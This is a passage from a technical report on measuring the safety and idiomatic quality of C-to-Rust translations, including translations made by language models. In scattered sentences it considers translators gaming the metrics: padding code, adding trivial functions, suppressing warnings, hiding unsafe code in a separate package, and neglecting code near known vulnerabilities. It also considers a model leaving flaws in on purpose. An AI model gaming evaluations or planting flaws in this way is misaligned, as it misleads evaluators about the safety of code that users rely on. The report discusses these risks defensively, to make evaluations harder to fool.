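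TRACTOR defines correct behaviour as whatever the compiled C program does on the evaluation machine. If undefined behaviour produces the same output every time, a translation must reproduce that output to be correct. Applied strictly, this rule would penalise a translator for fixing a buffer overflow. To avoid this, the evaluators exclude test inputs known to trigger undefined behaviour from the automatic score and assess those cases separately and informally.

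The exclusion is reasonable because such inputs have no agreed correct output, but they are also the inputs an attacker would send. A translation that keeps a parser's overflow can get the same correctness score as one that removes it, so only the count of unsafe operations or the informal assessment can reveal the difference.

### Whether known vulnerabilities survive

In 2025, Wu, Yang and Hua, in *Security Risks of Transpiling C Programs to Rust*, tested this on 25,183 small C programs from the Juliet Test Suite, each written to contain one known flaw. They translated every program with C2Rust and with GPT-4, then compiled and ran the results:

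| Outcome | C2Rust | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Did not compile | 9,319 (37.0%) | 11,915 (47.3%) |
| Compiled, then crashed or stopped | 4,882 (19.4%) | 3,803 (15.1%) |
| Ran with no visible error | 10,982 (43.6%) | 9,465 (37.6%) |

Wu and colleagues add the first two rows together and report that Rust's built-in checks detected 56.4 per cent of the vulnerabilities in C2Rust's output and 62.4 per cent in GPT-4's.

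These figures probably overstate what Rust detected. A program can fail to compile because of a translation error unrelated to the flaw. For example, none of C2Rust's translations of the 1,994 programs with input-validation flaws compiled. Rust has no compile-time rule against trusting unvalidated input, so a translation error is a likelier explanation. A migration team would also repair code that does not compile, and the flaw could remain after the repair. The second row has a similar problem because it includes crashes. When a raw pointer leads to an invalid address, the operating system stops the program, as it would have stopped the C program.

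Among the programs that did compile, about 70 per cent ran with no visible error under either translator. That doesn't mean that 70 per cent were still vulnerable. Wu and colleagues read a sample of 972 silent programs from C2Rust and 959 from GPT-4, and found three causes:

- Semantic correction means that the translation removed the flaw. One C program reserves 10 bytes for 10 integers, which need more space. The Rust version creates a vector of 10 integers, which always has the right size.
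- Behavioural masking means that the flaw is still there but has no visible effect. Adding one to the largest integer is undefined in C. The Rust translation uses `wrapping_add`, which returns a large negative number, and the program carries on with it.
- Latent unsafe preservation means that unsafe Rust reproduces the flaw. One C program copies too much data into a 50-byte buffer, and the translation does the same through raw pointers.

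The third cause matters most for memory safety, but the paper does not give each cause's share of the sample.

Wu and colleagues also used C2Rust and GPT-4 to translate code from two real vulnerabilities. In `sudo`, which lets a user run commands as an administrator, an argument ending in a backslash could push a pointer past the end of a buffer. Both translations kept that error. GPT-4 made the surrounding code look more like Rust, for example by using a library method to recognise spaces, but it still wrote through the raw pointer. The other vulnerability was in a Linux graphics driver that converted a 64-bit size to a 32-bit integer. C2Rust kept the conversion, while GPT-4 chose a 64-bit type, which avoided the overflow. Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to type inference and warn against relying on it.

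In *SafeTrans*, Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026) started from ordinary programs instead of planted flaws. They ran a model checker, a tool that searches a program's possible states for violations up to a set limit, on 2,653 contest solutions in C and found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities. Six models then translated the programs and, through the SafeTrans tool, tried to repair compiler errors and failed tests. GPT-4o's first translations of 558 programs failed to compile, and repair fixed 522 of them. This supports the suspicion that many of the rejections in Wu and colleagues' experiment were temporary.

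Farrukh and colleagues checked two classes of vulnerability by hand, and both persisted in some translations. The first was arithmetic overflow. In a debug build, Rust stops the program when an integer overflows, but by default a release build lets the number wrap around. Programmers can call methods such as `checked_add` to catch the overflow, but only 0.15 per cent of the correct translations did so. Wrapping is defined behaviour in Rust, but it becomes a memory hazard when unsafe code uses the result as a length or an address.

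The second class was null-pointer dereferences. The example that Farrukh and colleagues give is really a new bug. A C loop counts down from the number of keys in a tree node to the point where a new key belongs, and moves each key along by one. GPT-4o translated the loop as follows:

```rust
for i in ((*leaf).num_keys .. insertion_point).rev()
```

A Rust range must be written from the lower number to the higher, even if `.rev()` then reverses it. With one key and an insertion point of zero, the range from 1 to 0 is empty, so the loop never runs and a pointer in the node stays null. Unsafe code elsewhere later dereferences that pointer and crashes.

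Buffer overflows and array-bounds errors made up about 60 per cent of the flaws in the C programs, and Farrukh and colleagues did not check those by hand. In safe Rust, most of them would halt the program at run time.

Both experiments used models that are well out of date, so the percentages are a poor guide to how current models perform. More recent systems leave much less unsafe code, and latent unsafe preservation cannot occur without unsafe code. A repeat with current models would be more informative if it first repaired the translations until they compiled, then ran each one on the input that triggered the flaw in C.

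### What the detection tools find and miss

Miri is the most thorough of the tools that analyze a program as it runs. It interprets Rust code step by step and checks each memory access against the language's rules, including those on aliasing. It would report both of the bad calls to `dot_or_dotdot` above, but only if someone wrote them as tests. It would report nothing if it ran the existing program with valid file names. Wu and colleagues found Miri largely incompatible with C2Rust's output, because it could not execute calls to C library functions as simple as `time`. It is therefore least useful early in a migration, when the program contains the most unsafe code.

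Sanitizers work better on mixed programs. The compiler adds checks to the machine code, and the program runs at closer to normal speed. AddressSanitizer checks for accesses outside allocated memory or to memory already freed, and ThreadSanitizer checks for data races. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, AddressSanitizer caught another 2,283 memory-safety flaws in C2Rust's output, raising the detection rate for that category by about 27 percentage points, to 77 per cent. For GPT-4's output, the gain was 15 points. Like Miri, sanitizers examine only the code that runs. They also miss violations of Rust's aliasing rules that don't touch invalid memory.

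Static detectors read the code without running it, so they don't depend on tests. Rudra, which Yechan Bae and others published in 2021, searches Rust packages for known patterns of unsound code. Farrukh and colleagues ran Rudra, Miri and the analyser RAPx on their translations, and none of the three reported a problem. This is partly because integer overflow is not undefined behaviour in Rust, and partly because Rudra's patterns mostly concern generic library code that runs functions supplied by its callers, which is rare in translated contest programs. A clean report from these tools is therefore weak evidence that a translation is sound.

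Fuzzing runs code on large numbers of generated inputs. To test soundness, a fuzzer has to generate sequences of calls to the safe interface, such as creating a `Packet`, growing it and then reading from it. This can find errors that no existing caller triggers. Fuzzing is less suited to a function such as `dot_or_dotdot`. Arbitrary addresses will probably crash the function at once, which is predictable from its signature, while a fuzzer that generates only valid strings will never find the fault.

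A proof can show that a function declared safe causes no undefined behaviour for any caller that the compiler accepts. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes such a proof for the standard library's linked list. The proof verifies 19 functions directly and implies that five more are sound. Such proofs take specialist work, so they are more practical for a shared library than for every function that a model translates.

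Models can also search for unsound code. The confirmed findings of an AI-assisted audit of Rust libraries described on Openwall (2026) included soundness faults, and the auditors dropped or downgraded any finding they could not reproduce in the real software. The same standard would work for translations. For each safe function that contains an unsafe block, a model could try to write a safe caller that makes Miri report undefined behaviour. Such a caller would prove that the function is unsound, but failure to find one would not prove that it is sound.

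Such a search may go better if programmers document the code's conditions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 reviewed programs with 21 known logic bugs. It found 11 from the source code alone and 20 when the researchers also told it the rule each program was meant to follow. With fuzzing, it found none without the rule and one with it. Logic bugs are not soundness bugs, but the result suggests another drawback of deleting `unsafe` from a signature, because Rust programmers normally document a caller's obligations next to that keyword.

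### Code with no unsafe keyword still relies on its libraries

A translation with no unsafe code of its own may still run a great deal of it through Rust's standard library, which uses unsafe code for much of its work, including memory allocation and linked lists. Amazon Web Services counted about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library in 2024 and 57 reported soundness issues in three years, according to Slashdot's *Verify the Rust's Standard Library's 7,500 Unsafe Functions*.

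Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, reported several more on 9 November. Bae works at Microsoft's FORGE Lab, which found the bugs with an AI-powered scanner called Hyenas. In some cases, a program written entirely in safe Rust could trigger undefined behaviour. Bae groups the bugs into three patterns of misplaced trust:

- Unsafe code may trust other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. If a panic interrupts a function halfway through moving a list's elements, the clean-up code may free the same element twice.
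- Unsafe code may trust an implementation that the user supplies. For example, it might reserve memory for the number of items that a user's type claims to contain, then write more items than that.
- Unsafe code may trust the underlying system to behave as expected.

The standard library had already received far more scrutiny than any translated program is likely to get. The verification contest had found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities in it by the time the Rust Foundation reported on the results. If unsound functions survived that scrutiny, tests of a translator's output are unlikely to have found every unsound function in it.

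A bug in the standard library is a different kind of risk from an unsound function in a translation, because the library's maintainers can fix it once for everybody. It also affects hand-written Rust equally, so it isn't evidence of a translation's quality. An evaluator can reasonably assume that the standard library is sound for every translation, but not that a smaller package the translator chose to add is sound, since a translator could move its unsafe code into such a package and report none in the main program.

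The compiler can also be wrong. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes a fault reported in October 2026 that lets safe code read freed memory. The Rust Project's *Project Zero* sets the goal of fixing every known fault of this kind in the type system, so that only `unsafe` can cause undefined behaviour. According to the Rust Project's note on the October bug, exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code, so a translator is very unlikely to do it by accident. This offers little reassurance if an evaluator suspects that a model is leaving flaws in on purpose.

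## C idioms that survive in safe Rust

A Rust program can contain no unsafe code and call no C, yet keep the design of the C program it came from. The compiler can verify that such a program is memory-safe, but judging whether it is good Rust requires style checkers, complexity measures and human reviewers. The design also affects correctness, because some C mistakes survive in memory-safe code as logic errors.

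*Automatically Translating C to Rust*, by Jaemin Hong and Sukyoung Ryu, similarly distinguishes unsafe features from unidiomatic patterns in C2Rust's output. Unsafe features, such as raw pointers, undermine safety. C programmers adopted the unidiomatic patterns because C offers nothing better, but Rust developers find the resulting code hard to follow, which makes them less productive. Researchers have written static analyses to infer the information needed to replace non-array pointers, locks, unions with tags, and output parameters.

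### Five idioms and their mistakes

In each pair below, the first example is safe Rust that keeps the C idiom, and the second is what a skilled Rust developer might write.

A sentinel is a special return value, such as −1, that signals failure. Suppose that user IDs below 100 belong to administrators:

```rust
// C idiom: returns -1 if there is no such user
fn user_id(name: &str) -> i32 { ... }
if user_id(name) < 100 { allow_admin(); }

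// Idiomatic Rust
fn user_id(name: &str) -> Option<u32> { ... }
if let Some(id) = user_id(name) {
    if id < 100 { allow_admin(); }
}
```

The first version gives an unknown user administrator rights because −1 is less than 100, and the same code in C would too. The second version returns an `Option`, which is either `Some` value or `None`, so the comparison `user_id(name) < 100` would not compile. A programmer could still give the unknown user administrator rights by writing `user_id(name) < Some(100)`, because Rust orders `None` below every `Some`.

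An output parameter is a parameter through which a function delivers its result. Hong and Ryu's example rounds a fraction to an integer, and a safe version of it could look like this:

```rust
// C idiom: returns -1 on failure, otherwise writes to res
fn frac_to_int(f: &Frac, res: &mut i32) -> i32 {
    if f.den == 0 { return -1; }
    *res = f.num / f.den;
    0
}

// Idiomatic Rust
fn frac_to_int(f: &Frac) -> Option<i32> {
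    if f.den == 0 { return None; }
    Some(f.num / f.den)
}
```

A caller that forgets to check for −1 will use whatever `res` held before the call. In the second version, the caller has to handle `None` before it can use the number. To make this change automatically, Hong and Ryu's analysis has to determine which parameters are outputs and whether the function always writes to them. If a function always produces several results, it can return them together as a tuple.

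C programmers often pair a union with a tag, an integer that records which field is in use. Reading a union field is unsafe in Rust, but a translator can avoid the union by storing all the fields side by side:

```rust
// C idiom: kind 0 means number, kind 1 means text
struct Value { kind: u8, num: i64, text: String }

// Idiomatic Rust
enum Value { Num(i64), Text(String) }
```

In C, reading the wrong field can make the program treat a number as a pointer. In the first Rust version, it returns a valid but meaningless value, such as an old number left in `num`. The `enum` stores the tag and the data together, and the compiler lets the program read the number only in code that has first checked that the value is a `Num`.

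Global variables that any function can change are common in C. Safe Rust allows them only in forms that rule out data races, such as the atomic counter in this example, which limits the number of sessions:

```rust
// C idiom
static USED: AtomicUsize = AtomicUsize::new(0);
if USED.load(SeqCst) < LIMIT {
    USED.fetch_add(1, SeqCst);
    start_session();
}

// Idiomatic Rust
fn admit(s: &mut Sessions) -> bool {
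    if s.used >= LIMIT { return false; }
    s.used += 1;
    true
}
```

Each access to `USED` is safe on its own, but two threads can both pass the check before either adds one, so the program can exceed its limit. In the second version, no other code can touch `s` while `admit` runs. If several threads share the sessions, the program needs a lock. Rust's standard lock contains the data it protects, so a thread cannot reach the data without taking the lock. In C, the lock and the data are separate, so a programmer can easily take the wrong lock.

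An index loop steps through an array by number. If it runs past the end, a bounds check stops the program. However, the check compares the index with the size of the whole array, which may be larger than the part that holds current data. Here a server echoes a message back to a client and reuses a 16-kilobyte buffer for every request:

```rust
// C idiom: the client states the length
for i in 0..claimed { reply.push(buf[i]); }

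// Idiomatic Rust: a slice of the bytes that arrived
for b in &buf[..received] { reply.push(*b); }
```

If a client sends five bytes and claims to have sent 1,000, the first loop returns 995 bytes from earlier requests. The leak resembles Heartbleed but is smaller, because it cannot extend beyond the buffer. The loop contains no unsafe code, and every access is within bounds.

### Handles in place of pointers

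Programs with many objects that refer to each other, such as graphs, are hard to express with Rust's references. A common solution is to store the objects in an array and refer to each by its position. This number, or handle, does the job of a pointer, but the borrow checker does not connect it with the object. The following program keeps login sessions in an array and reuses empty slots:

```rust
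struct Session { user: String }

fn open(slots: &mut Vec<Option<Session>>, user: &str) -> usize {
    let s = Some(Session { user: user.to_string() });
    match slots.iter().position(|x| x.is_none()) {
        Some(i) => { slots[i] = s; i }
        None    => { slots.push(s); slots.len() - 1 }
    }
}

let mut slots = Vec::new();
let alice = open(&mut slots, "alice");    // slot 0
slots[alice] = None;                      // Alice logs out
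let bob = open(&mut slots, "bob");        // slot 0 again
println!("{}", slots[alice].as_ref().unwrap().user);   // prints "bob"
```

Alice's stale handle still works, but it now leads to Bob's session. If nobody had logged in after her, the slot would be empty and `unwrap` would stop the program. In C, the same mistake with pointers would be a use-after-free.

The Rust version is less dangerous than the C one. An attacker can reach only other objects in the same array, whereas a use-after-free in C may let them corrupt unrelated memory and run code. But if the objects are sessions, keys or permissions, reaching another user's object may be all the attacker needs.

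The usual remedy is to give each slot a generation number and store that number in the handle. The slot's number goes up by one when the program empties the slot. Alice's handle would then be slot 0, generation 0. After she logs out, the slot moves to generation 1, and Bob's handle gets that number. A lookup with Alice's handle fails because its generation, 0, does not match the slot's, which is now 1.

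Translation can also keep tools from detecting this bug. AddressSanitizer could catch the use-after-free in the C program if a test triggered it, but it would report nothing in the Rust program because every access is to valid memory. A linter cannot easily flag the handle either, because it is an ordinary number. Experienced Rust programmers use handles too, so a reviewer has to check what happens when the program reuses a slot.

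The table shows what happens to typical C mistakes when a translator keeps each idiom in safe Rust. `RefCell` is a Rust type that checks the borrowing rules while the program runs.

| Idiom | C failure that is gone | Becomes a crash | Survives as a logic error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel return value | Access before the start of an array | Using −1 as an array index | Treating −1 as a real result |
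| Output parameter | Writing through an invalid pointer | Usually nothing | Using the old value after a failure |
| Union with a tag | Reading a number as a pointer | An unknown tag, if the code treats it as impossible | Reading the field that is not in use |
| Global mutable state | Data race | Conflicting borrows of a `RefCell` | Acting on a check that is out of date |
| Index loop | Access outside the array | Running past the end | Stopping early or reading old data |
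| Integer handle | Use-after-free | Using the handle of an empty slot | Reading or changing another object |

### How evaluators measure C style

The most common measure is the number of warnings from the style checker Clippy. Tadesse and colleagues report warnings per thousand lines of Rust in their comparison of GNU utilities, but a translator can lower this rate by padding its output. Dehghan and colleagues prevent this in their evaluation of Rustine by multiplying the rate by the growth in code size. They call the result idiomaticity, although a lower score is better.

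Rustine's idiomaticity score leaves out Clippy's style group, which Dehghan and colleagues count under readability. That group includes the advice to replace an index loop with an iterator, so a translation full of index loops can get a perfect score.

Cyclomatic complexity counts the paths through a function. A function without branches or loops scores 1, and each `if` or loop adds one. The score measures how hard a function is to read and test, but it hardly depends on whether the function uses the idioms above. Both versions of `frac_to_int`, for example, score 2. For TRACTOR, Okhravi and colleagues average the complexity over all functions in a project, so a translator can improve the result by adding trivial functions. Adding nine functions that score 1 to a project whose only function scores 20 lowers the average from 20 to 2.9.

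TRACTOR therefore also uses human reviewers, who grade six aspects of each translation from 1 (anti-idiomatic) to 5 (good enough to teach from). A 3 means the translator used the common Rust idioms correctly with occasional lapses.

| Aspect | Example of what earns the lowest grade |
|---|---|
| Project structure | All the code in one undivided file |
| Ownership and data flow | Copying data throughout to satisfy the borrow checker |
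| Error handling and unsafe code | Sentinels such as −1 |
| Types and abstractions | Integer flags where an `enum` belongs |
| Expression and control flow | Index loops |
| Interface, naming and documentation | Public functions without documentation |

The rubric does not name output parameters or integer handles, but its higher grades for types require interfaces that make misuse a compile error. Okhravi and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the C first and agree on how a skilled developer would translate it. The reviewers then grade the Rust independently, explain their grades and discuss large disagreements.

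Automated findings can limit the grades that human reviewers give. Any unresolved warning from Clippy's correctness or suspicious group caps the grade for error handling and unsafe code at 2, and a finding from the analyser RAPx that points to undefined behaviour caps it at 1. This rule stops reviewers from overlooking a serious fault in attractive code, but it can also penalise something minor. For example, Clippy's correctness group warns against typing out the digits of pi instead of using the standard library's constant, which has nothing to do with error handling or unsafe code.

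### What the measures miss

Warning counts are a poor substitute for human judgement. Okhravi and colleagues cite work by Weimer and others that found the expected negative correlations between warning counts and human rubric scores in four cohorts, but they were weak. Human grades are also imperfect because reviewers can be inconsistent. Hong and Ryu consider idioms too subjective for a complete list of what remains to be fixed.

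Clippy also checks mainly for misuse of Rust's own features, so it can miss the same fault written in C style. For example, it warns about a Rust vector with uninitialised contents, but Tadesse and colleagues point out that it may not warn about a raw pointer to uninitialised memory. In C2Rust's output, Clippy did not flag a group of global mutable variables that threads could access without synchronisation. For a function that passed on a reference to a global mutable variable, it warned only about missing documentation.

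Some of Clippy's warnings are misleading. Clippy flagged a detailed comment in a hand-written function, which explained a fast way to copy data, because its first paragraph was too long. It did not flag a much less informative comment from TranslationGym, a tool that has a model translate C directly. TranslationGym had also put a global file name behind a wrapper type called `InfileWrapper`. Clippy warned that the type lacked a standard way to create a default value, but not that its `get` method still read the global variable on every call.

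Tadesse and colleagues used GPT-4o as a second checker. It found thread-safety and error-handling problems where Clippy reported none, but it sometimes invented categories outside the 18 it had to choose from. They did not use its warnings to make claims about actual defects.

Suppressing warnings with an `allow` attribute is an easier way to lower the count. Dehghan and colleagues found that C2Rust's default settings suppress Clippy warnings, and they changed the settings before comparing tools. Without that change, C2Rust's output would have looked more idiomatic than it was.

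Suppressing a Clippy warning can be legitimate, and Okhravi and colleagues ask for a comment that justifies it. They accept, for example, a translation that writes pi as a literal number instead of using Rust's standard constant. According to its comment, the standard 32-bit constant would not match the C program, which calculates angles with 64-bit numbers. But the translation declares its own constant as a 32-bit number too, so the two have the same value and the comment does not justify the suppression. Reviewers have to check such comments against the code. An evaluator can at least remove every `allow` attribute, rerun Clippy and report the warning counts with and without them.

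### `pwd` in 163 lines

Code size is a cruder measure of how much of the C design remains. Tadesse and colleagues list the sizes of four Rust versions of each of seven utilities. The hand-written versions come from uutils, the volunteer rewrite.

| Lines of Rust | C2Rust | C2SaferRust | TranslationGym | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `pwd` | 5,859 | 5,733 | 1,879 | 163 |
| `cat` | 7,460 | 7,280 | 2,575 | 890 |
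| `split` | 13,848 | 12,993 | 4,755 | 3,301 |
| All seven | 65,117 | 62,443 | 23,390 | 10,465 |

C2SaferRust's versions are only about 4 per cent smaller than C2Rust's, which suggests that C2SaferRust kept most of the C structure. TranslationGym's are about a third of the size of C2Rust's, but still more than twice the size of the hand-written ones.

The 163 lines of good Rust may not do everything that C2Rust's 5,859 lines do. The uutils developers aim to match the behaviour of the GNU programs, but they wrote their own implementations, and Tadesse and colleagues did not compare features. For instance, a short `pwd` may omit the fallback for directories that the operating system cannot report. The line counts also include comments and attributes but exclude any library code that a utility relies on.

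Clippy's warnings hardly reflected these differences. In pairwise statistical tests, they distinguished the hand-written programs from C2Rust's translations but not from C2SaferRust's, even though C2SaferRust's are six times as long as the hand-written programs.

### Translating from a description

Giving a model C code may be enough to make it copy the code's design. Tadesse and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Source Code* with GPT-5.2 and 300 small C programs from CodeNet. The model translated each program from the C code, a plain-English specification, or both.

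The same model wrote the specifications. It was told to describe what a program guarantees, not how it works, and to leave out variable names, library functions and loop types. To check a specification, the model wrote a new C program from it. If that program failed the tests, the model revised the specification, up to three times. Each translation into Rust also had up to three attempts.

| | C code only | Specification only | Both |
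|---|---|---|---|
| Translations that pass all tests | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.3% |
| Sentinels replaced by `Option` | 1.3% | 58.7% | 45.5% |
| Data structures replaced | 4% | 78.7% | 66.2% |
| Algorithms replaced | 1.7% | 90.7% | 67.6% |
| Clippy warnings per 1,000 lines of C | 70 | 30 | 53 |
| Unsafe blocks | 82 | 14 | 22 |
| Cyclomatic complexity per program | 19.7 | 17.2 | 16.6 |
| Estimated cost | $4.34 | $17.29 | $17.18 |

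Specifications reduced C-style patterns. Given only the C code, the model kept the C loop structures in 91 per cent of translations, variable names in 98 per cent and fixed-size arrays in 70 per cent. Translations made from the specification alone had fewer C patterns than those made from both the specification and the C code, but slightly higher complexity. Tadesse and colleagues attribute this to extra bounds checks and uses of `Option`, so changes that make a program more robust can worsen its complexity score.

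TRACTOR's cap would also have wrongly favoured the translations from C code. They had two warnings from Clippy's correctness group, while the specification-only translations had six, all from redundant checks that could never fail in Rust. The counts are small, but each warning would cap a grade.

The translations improved in style but lost some correctness. When the model used specifications it had not checked, only 86.3 per cent of the specification-only translations passed. One of the C programs calculates cube roots by repeatedly improving a guess and prints the result once it is close enough. The specification omitted the starting guess, so the model chose its own, and the Rust program printed slightly different numbers. The corrected specification included the guess and the formula, which brought back part of the C method.

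Even the 95.3 per cent may be too high, because the same tests checked both the specifications and the translations. The paper attributes its pattern counts to the 285 programs that passed in all three settings, but several of the percentages match a total of 300 and cannot come from 285, so the counts may include some failed translations.

The programs are also short and self-contained, and the specifications do not cover ownership, aliasing or shared global state. The study therefore provides little evidence about the idioms hardest to remove from a large program. A specification can list the C program's unstated assumptions as preconditions, such as an index always being within range. The Rust then uses safe indexing and stops if an attacker breaks the assumption, whereas the C would access memory outside the array.

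### Whether idiom matters for security

One view is that idiom matters only for maintenance. A memory-safe translation has already removed the bugs behind most serious vulnerabilities in C, and renaming a variable or replacing a loop usually changes nothing an attacker can exploit. Hong and Ryu separate safety from productivity, which fits this view. Okhravi and colleagues rank idiomatic style last of their four criteria, after correctness, safety and performance.

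Keeping the C design can help security. Reviewers can compare two programs more easily when they have the same structure, which was Bun's reason for staying close to its Zig code. A redesign can also remove a protection that looks like a bad habit. Cryptographic code in C often compares two secrets with a loop that always runs to the end, so that its running time doesn't depend on where they differ. An idiomatic `a == b` may stop at the first difference and leak its position through timing. Both versions return the same result, so a description of what the function returns wouldn't distinguish them.

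In the opposing view, Rust's idioms prevent security bugs as well as confusion. Okhravi and colleagues also hold that idiomatic code is safer because it benefits more from the compiler's checks. In the `user_id` example, replacing the sentinel removes a flaw that gave strangers administrator rights. Hong and Ryu themselves describe output parameters as error-prone. They also cite an estimate that Rust could have exposed more than half of the vulnerabilities in cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool. The rest, which could be a large minority, might survive a faithful translation.

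Readable code also makes deliberate faults easier to find. TRACTOR's second set of test programs includes a few from the Underhanded C Contest, whose entrants hide misbehaviour in innocent-looking code. A faithful translation of such a program could be memory-safe and still misbehave, and if it kept the original structure, the misbehaviour would be just as hard to see.

None of these studies compares the number of vulnerabilities in idiomatic and transliterated versions of the same program, so the disagreement rests on examples, which suggest that the effect on security depends on the idiom. Variable names and most loops mainly affect maintenance. Sentinels, tags, shared state and handles can determine who gets access to what, at least in critical code. A Clippy total or an average grade combines all of these idioms, so an evaluator concerned with security would learn more by checking how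 the critical code uses the last four.

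## Where the remaining unsafe code is

A project-wide count of unsafe code doesn't show where that code is. Two migrations can achieve the same reduction even though one made the network packet parser much safer and the other didn't change it. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to record which functions contain the unsafe operations and whether untrusted input can reach them.

### Two migrations with the same total

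Suppose C2Rust's version of a program contains 1,000 unsafe operations, with 800 in utility code that reads settings, formats text and writes logs, and 200 in the parser of untrusted input. A skewed migration removes 95 per cent of the unsafe operations in the utility code and none in the parser. An even migration removes 76 per cent in each.

| Unsafe operations | Before | Skewed migration | Even migration |
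|---|---|---|---|
| Utility code | 800 | 40 | 192 |
| Parser | 200 | 200 | 48 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 240 |
| Reduction in total | | 76% | 76% |

An attacker who sends malformed packets can try to exploit 200 unsafe operations in one program and 48 in the other. The number of unsafe operations per line of C would not show this difference, because both programs have the same total and come from the same C source.

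If critical code holds a share *c* of the unsafe operations, a translator can leave all of it unchanged and still achieve a total reduction of up to 1 − *c*. In the example, the parser holds 20 per cent of the operations, so only a reduction of more than 80 per cent would prove that the translator had removed any from the parser. If the parser held 5 per cent, the reduction would have to exceed 95 per cent. Critical code is often a small part of a program, so even a large total reduction can be weak evidence that the critical code has become safer.

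### Measures that take location into account

The simplest remedy is to report a conversion rate for each component, meaning the share of its original unsafe operations that the translator removed. The skewed migration then scores 95 per cent for utility code and 0 for the parser, while the even one scores 76 per cent for each. To compute the rates, an evaluator assigns every C function to a component and totals each component's unsafe operations before and after the migration. The functions should be assigned before the translation, because otherwise someone could move a function that proved hard to convert into the component whose rate it lowers least.

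The evaluator also has to match Rust functions to C ones. ENCRUST matches them by name, because C2Rust keeps the C names. A translator that redesigns the program may split or merge functions, and then someone has to match them by hand.

Unsafe operations can also move between functions. Sim and colleagues give `gettext_quote`, a function in `cat` that takes a C string, as one example. At first, a wrapper converts the raw pointer to a safe reference in one place. When ENCRUST removes the wrapper, it copies the unsafe conversion to each call site. If the callers belong to another component, `gettext_quote`'s component looks safer and theirs looks less safe, although the program makes the same conversions.

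Some evaluators may want a single number. They could count each operation in the parser as *w* operations. For the skewed migration, the weighted reduction would be:

```
760 / (800 + 200w)
```

With *w* = 1 the score is 76 per cent, and with *w* = 10 it is 27 per cent. The even migration scores 76 per cent at any weight. Nothing in the program determines the right weight, so publishing the component rates is clearer.

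A component's name is also only a rough guide to exposure, because a parser calls utility functions. A better measure is the number of unsafe operations reachable from the functions that handle input. The evaluator lists the functions that receive data from a network, a file or a device, then follows the call graph, a map of which functions call which others. It is the same search as the one from exported symbols, with different starting points. Suppose the example program has this call graph, where `parse_packet` stands for the whole parser and the three utility names each stand for a group of functions:

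```
main
├── load_settings
├── write_log
└── receive_packet
    └── parse_packet
        └── copy_string
```

The search starts at `receive_packet` and marks `parse_packet` and `copy_string`. If each migration works at the same rate throughout the utility code, the counts are as follows:

| Unsafe operations | Before | Skewed migration | Even migration |
|---|---|---|---|
| `load_settings` | 600 | 30 | 144 |
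| `write_log` | 100 | 5 | 24 |
| `copy_string` | 100 | 5 | 24 |
| `parse_packet` | 200 | 200 | 48 |
| Reachable from `receive_packet` | 300 | 205 | 72 |
| Reduction in reachable operations | | 32% | 76% |

The result depends on where the search starts. If `main` read the packets itself, the search would mark the whole program, and the measure would equal the total amount of unsafe code. The search follows calls, not data. If `parse_packet` stores a length from the packet and `write_log` later copies that many bytes, an attacker controls the length of the copy, but the search does not mark `write_log`. A data-flow analysis could catch this but would raise more false alarms.

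An evaluator can also count the unsafe operations that run during fuzzing. This requires a build that records each unsafe operation as it executes, and a fuzzer that feeds generated input to the input-handling functions. Each operation should be counted once, however often it runs, or a single loop could dominate the count. To compare two translations, the evaluator should run both on the same inputs. The evaluator should also publish the code coverage, because a low count may only mean that the inputs failed a checksum test and the code after it never ran.

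Sim and colleagues already have most of what is needed to measure exposure. For eight C libraries without tests, they wrote programs that pass arbitrary bytes to each library's public functions, and used the fuzzer AFL++ to collect 1,000 inputs per library. The inputs reach 631 of the libraries' 1,156 functions. But they use the inputs to check behaviour, so they discard any that crash the C program, since a crash gives no stable output to compare with. Those discarded inputs would be among the most useful for measuring exposure.

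The most direct check is to examine the code where past vulnerabilities were. For each one, the evaluator finds the patch that fixed it, locates the corresponding code in the migrated program and records whether it is safe Rust, unsafe Rust, missing or still C. In a stronger version, the evaluator puts the old flaw back and runs the input that triggered it. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026) did this with mujs, a JavaScript interpreter of about 17,000 lines. They restored 20 historical vulnerabilities to the current C code, then translated it with their system, Reboot. They report that the Rust version eliminated the memory vulnerabilities, including buffer overflows and use-after-free errors.

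Such a result is convincing only if the feature that contained the flaw still works. The six interpreters translated by Reboot passed all the tests it was given but only 62 to 92 per cent of tests it was not given. An attack might fail only because the translation implements the targeted feature wrongly. Past vulnerabilities are also few and public, so a translator could take special care with the affected code and neglect nearby functions.

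Published evaluations of translators rarely include any of these measures. Nitin and colleagues came close by reporting unsafe lines separately for the functions their tests run. Tests show which functions run in ordinary use, but an attacker may reach other functions.

### Tools that rank functions by unsafe code

The tool Siderophile can supply much of the data for the reachability measure. The security firm Trail of Bits wrote it when a client delivered a massive Rust codebase with little time for review and the team did not know where to start fuzzing (*Siderophile*, 2019). It looks for unsafe functions, expressions and trait methods in a package's dependencies, then follows the call graph up to the functions in the package that use them.

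The output lists functions, each with a "badness" score, which Docs.rs' *siderophile 0.1.4* defines as the approximate number of unsafe expressions that the program evaluates when the function runs. If every unsafe operation in the example counted once, `main` would score 240 after either migration, because all of them are reachable from it. `receive_packet` would score 205 after the skewed migration and 72 after the even one, which are the reachable totals in the table above.

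Siderophile's ranking is less useful for this purpose because it is based on the amount of unsafe code and doesn't account for who controls a function's input. After the even migration, `load_settings` would score 144 and rank above the parser, although only the administrator can change the settings file. The evaluator therefore has to choose the relevant rows.

Like other counts of unsafe Rust, the score also leaves out C code, so a function that only calls a C parser could rank near the bottom.

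When Siderophile was released, its team had already found that it behaved incorrectly on certain packages (Smith, 2019, *Siderophile*). The latest release dates from September 2022 (Lib.rs, 2022, *Siderophile*), and Docs.rs failed to build that version (Docs.rs, *siderophile 0.2.1*). The tool may need repairs before it works with current Rust code.

Smith credits two other tools. One, cargo-geiger, counts the unsafe code in each package a program depends on. If a project kept its parser in a separate package, this count would be enough to show the skewed migration.

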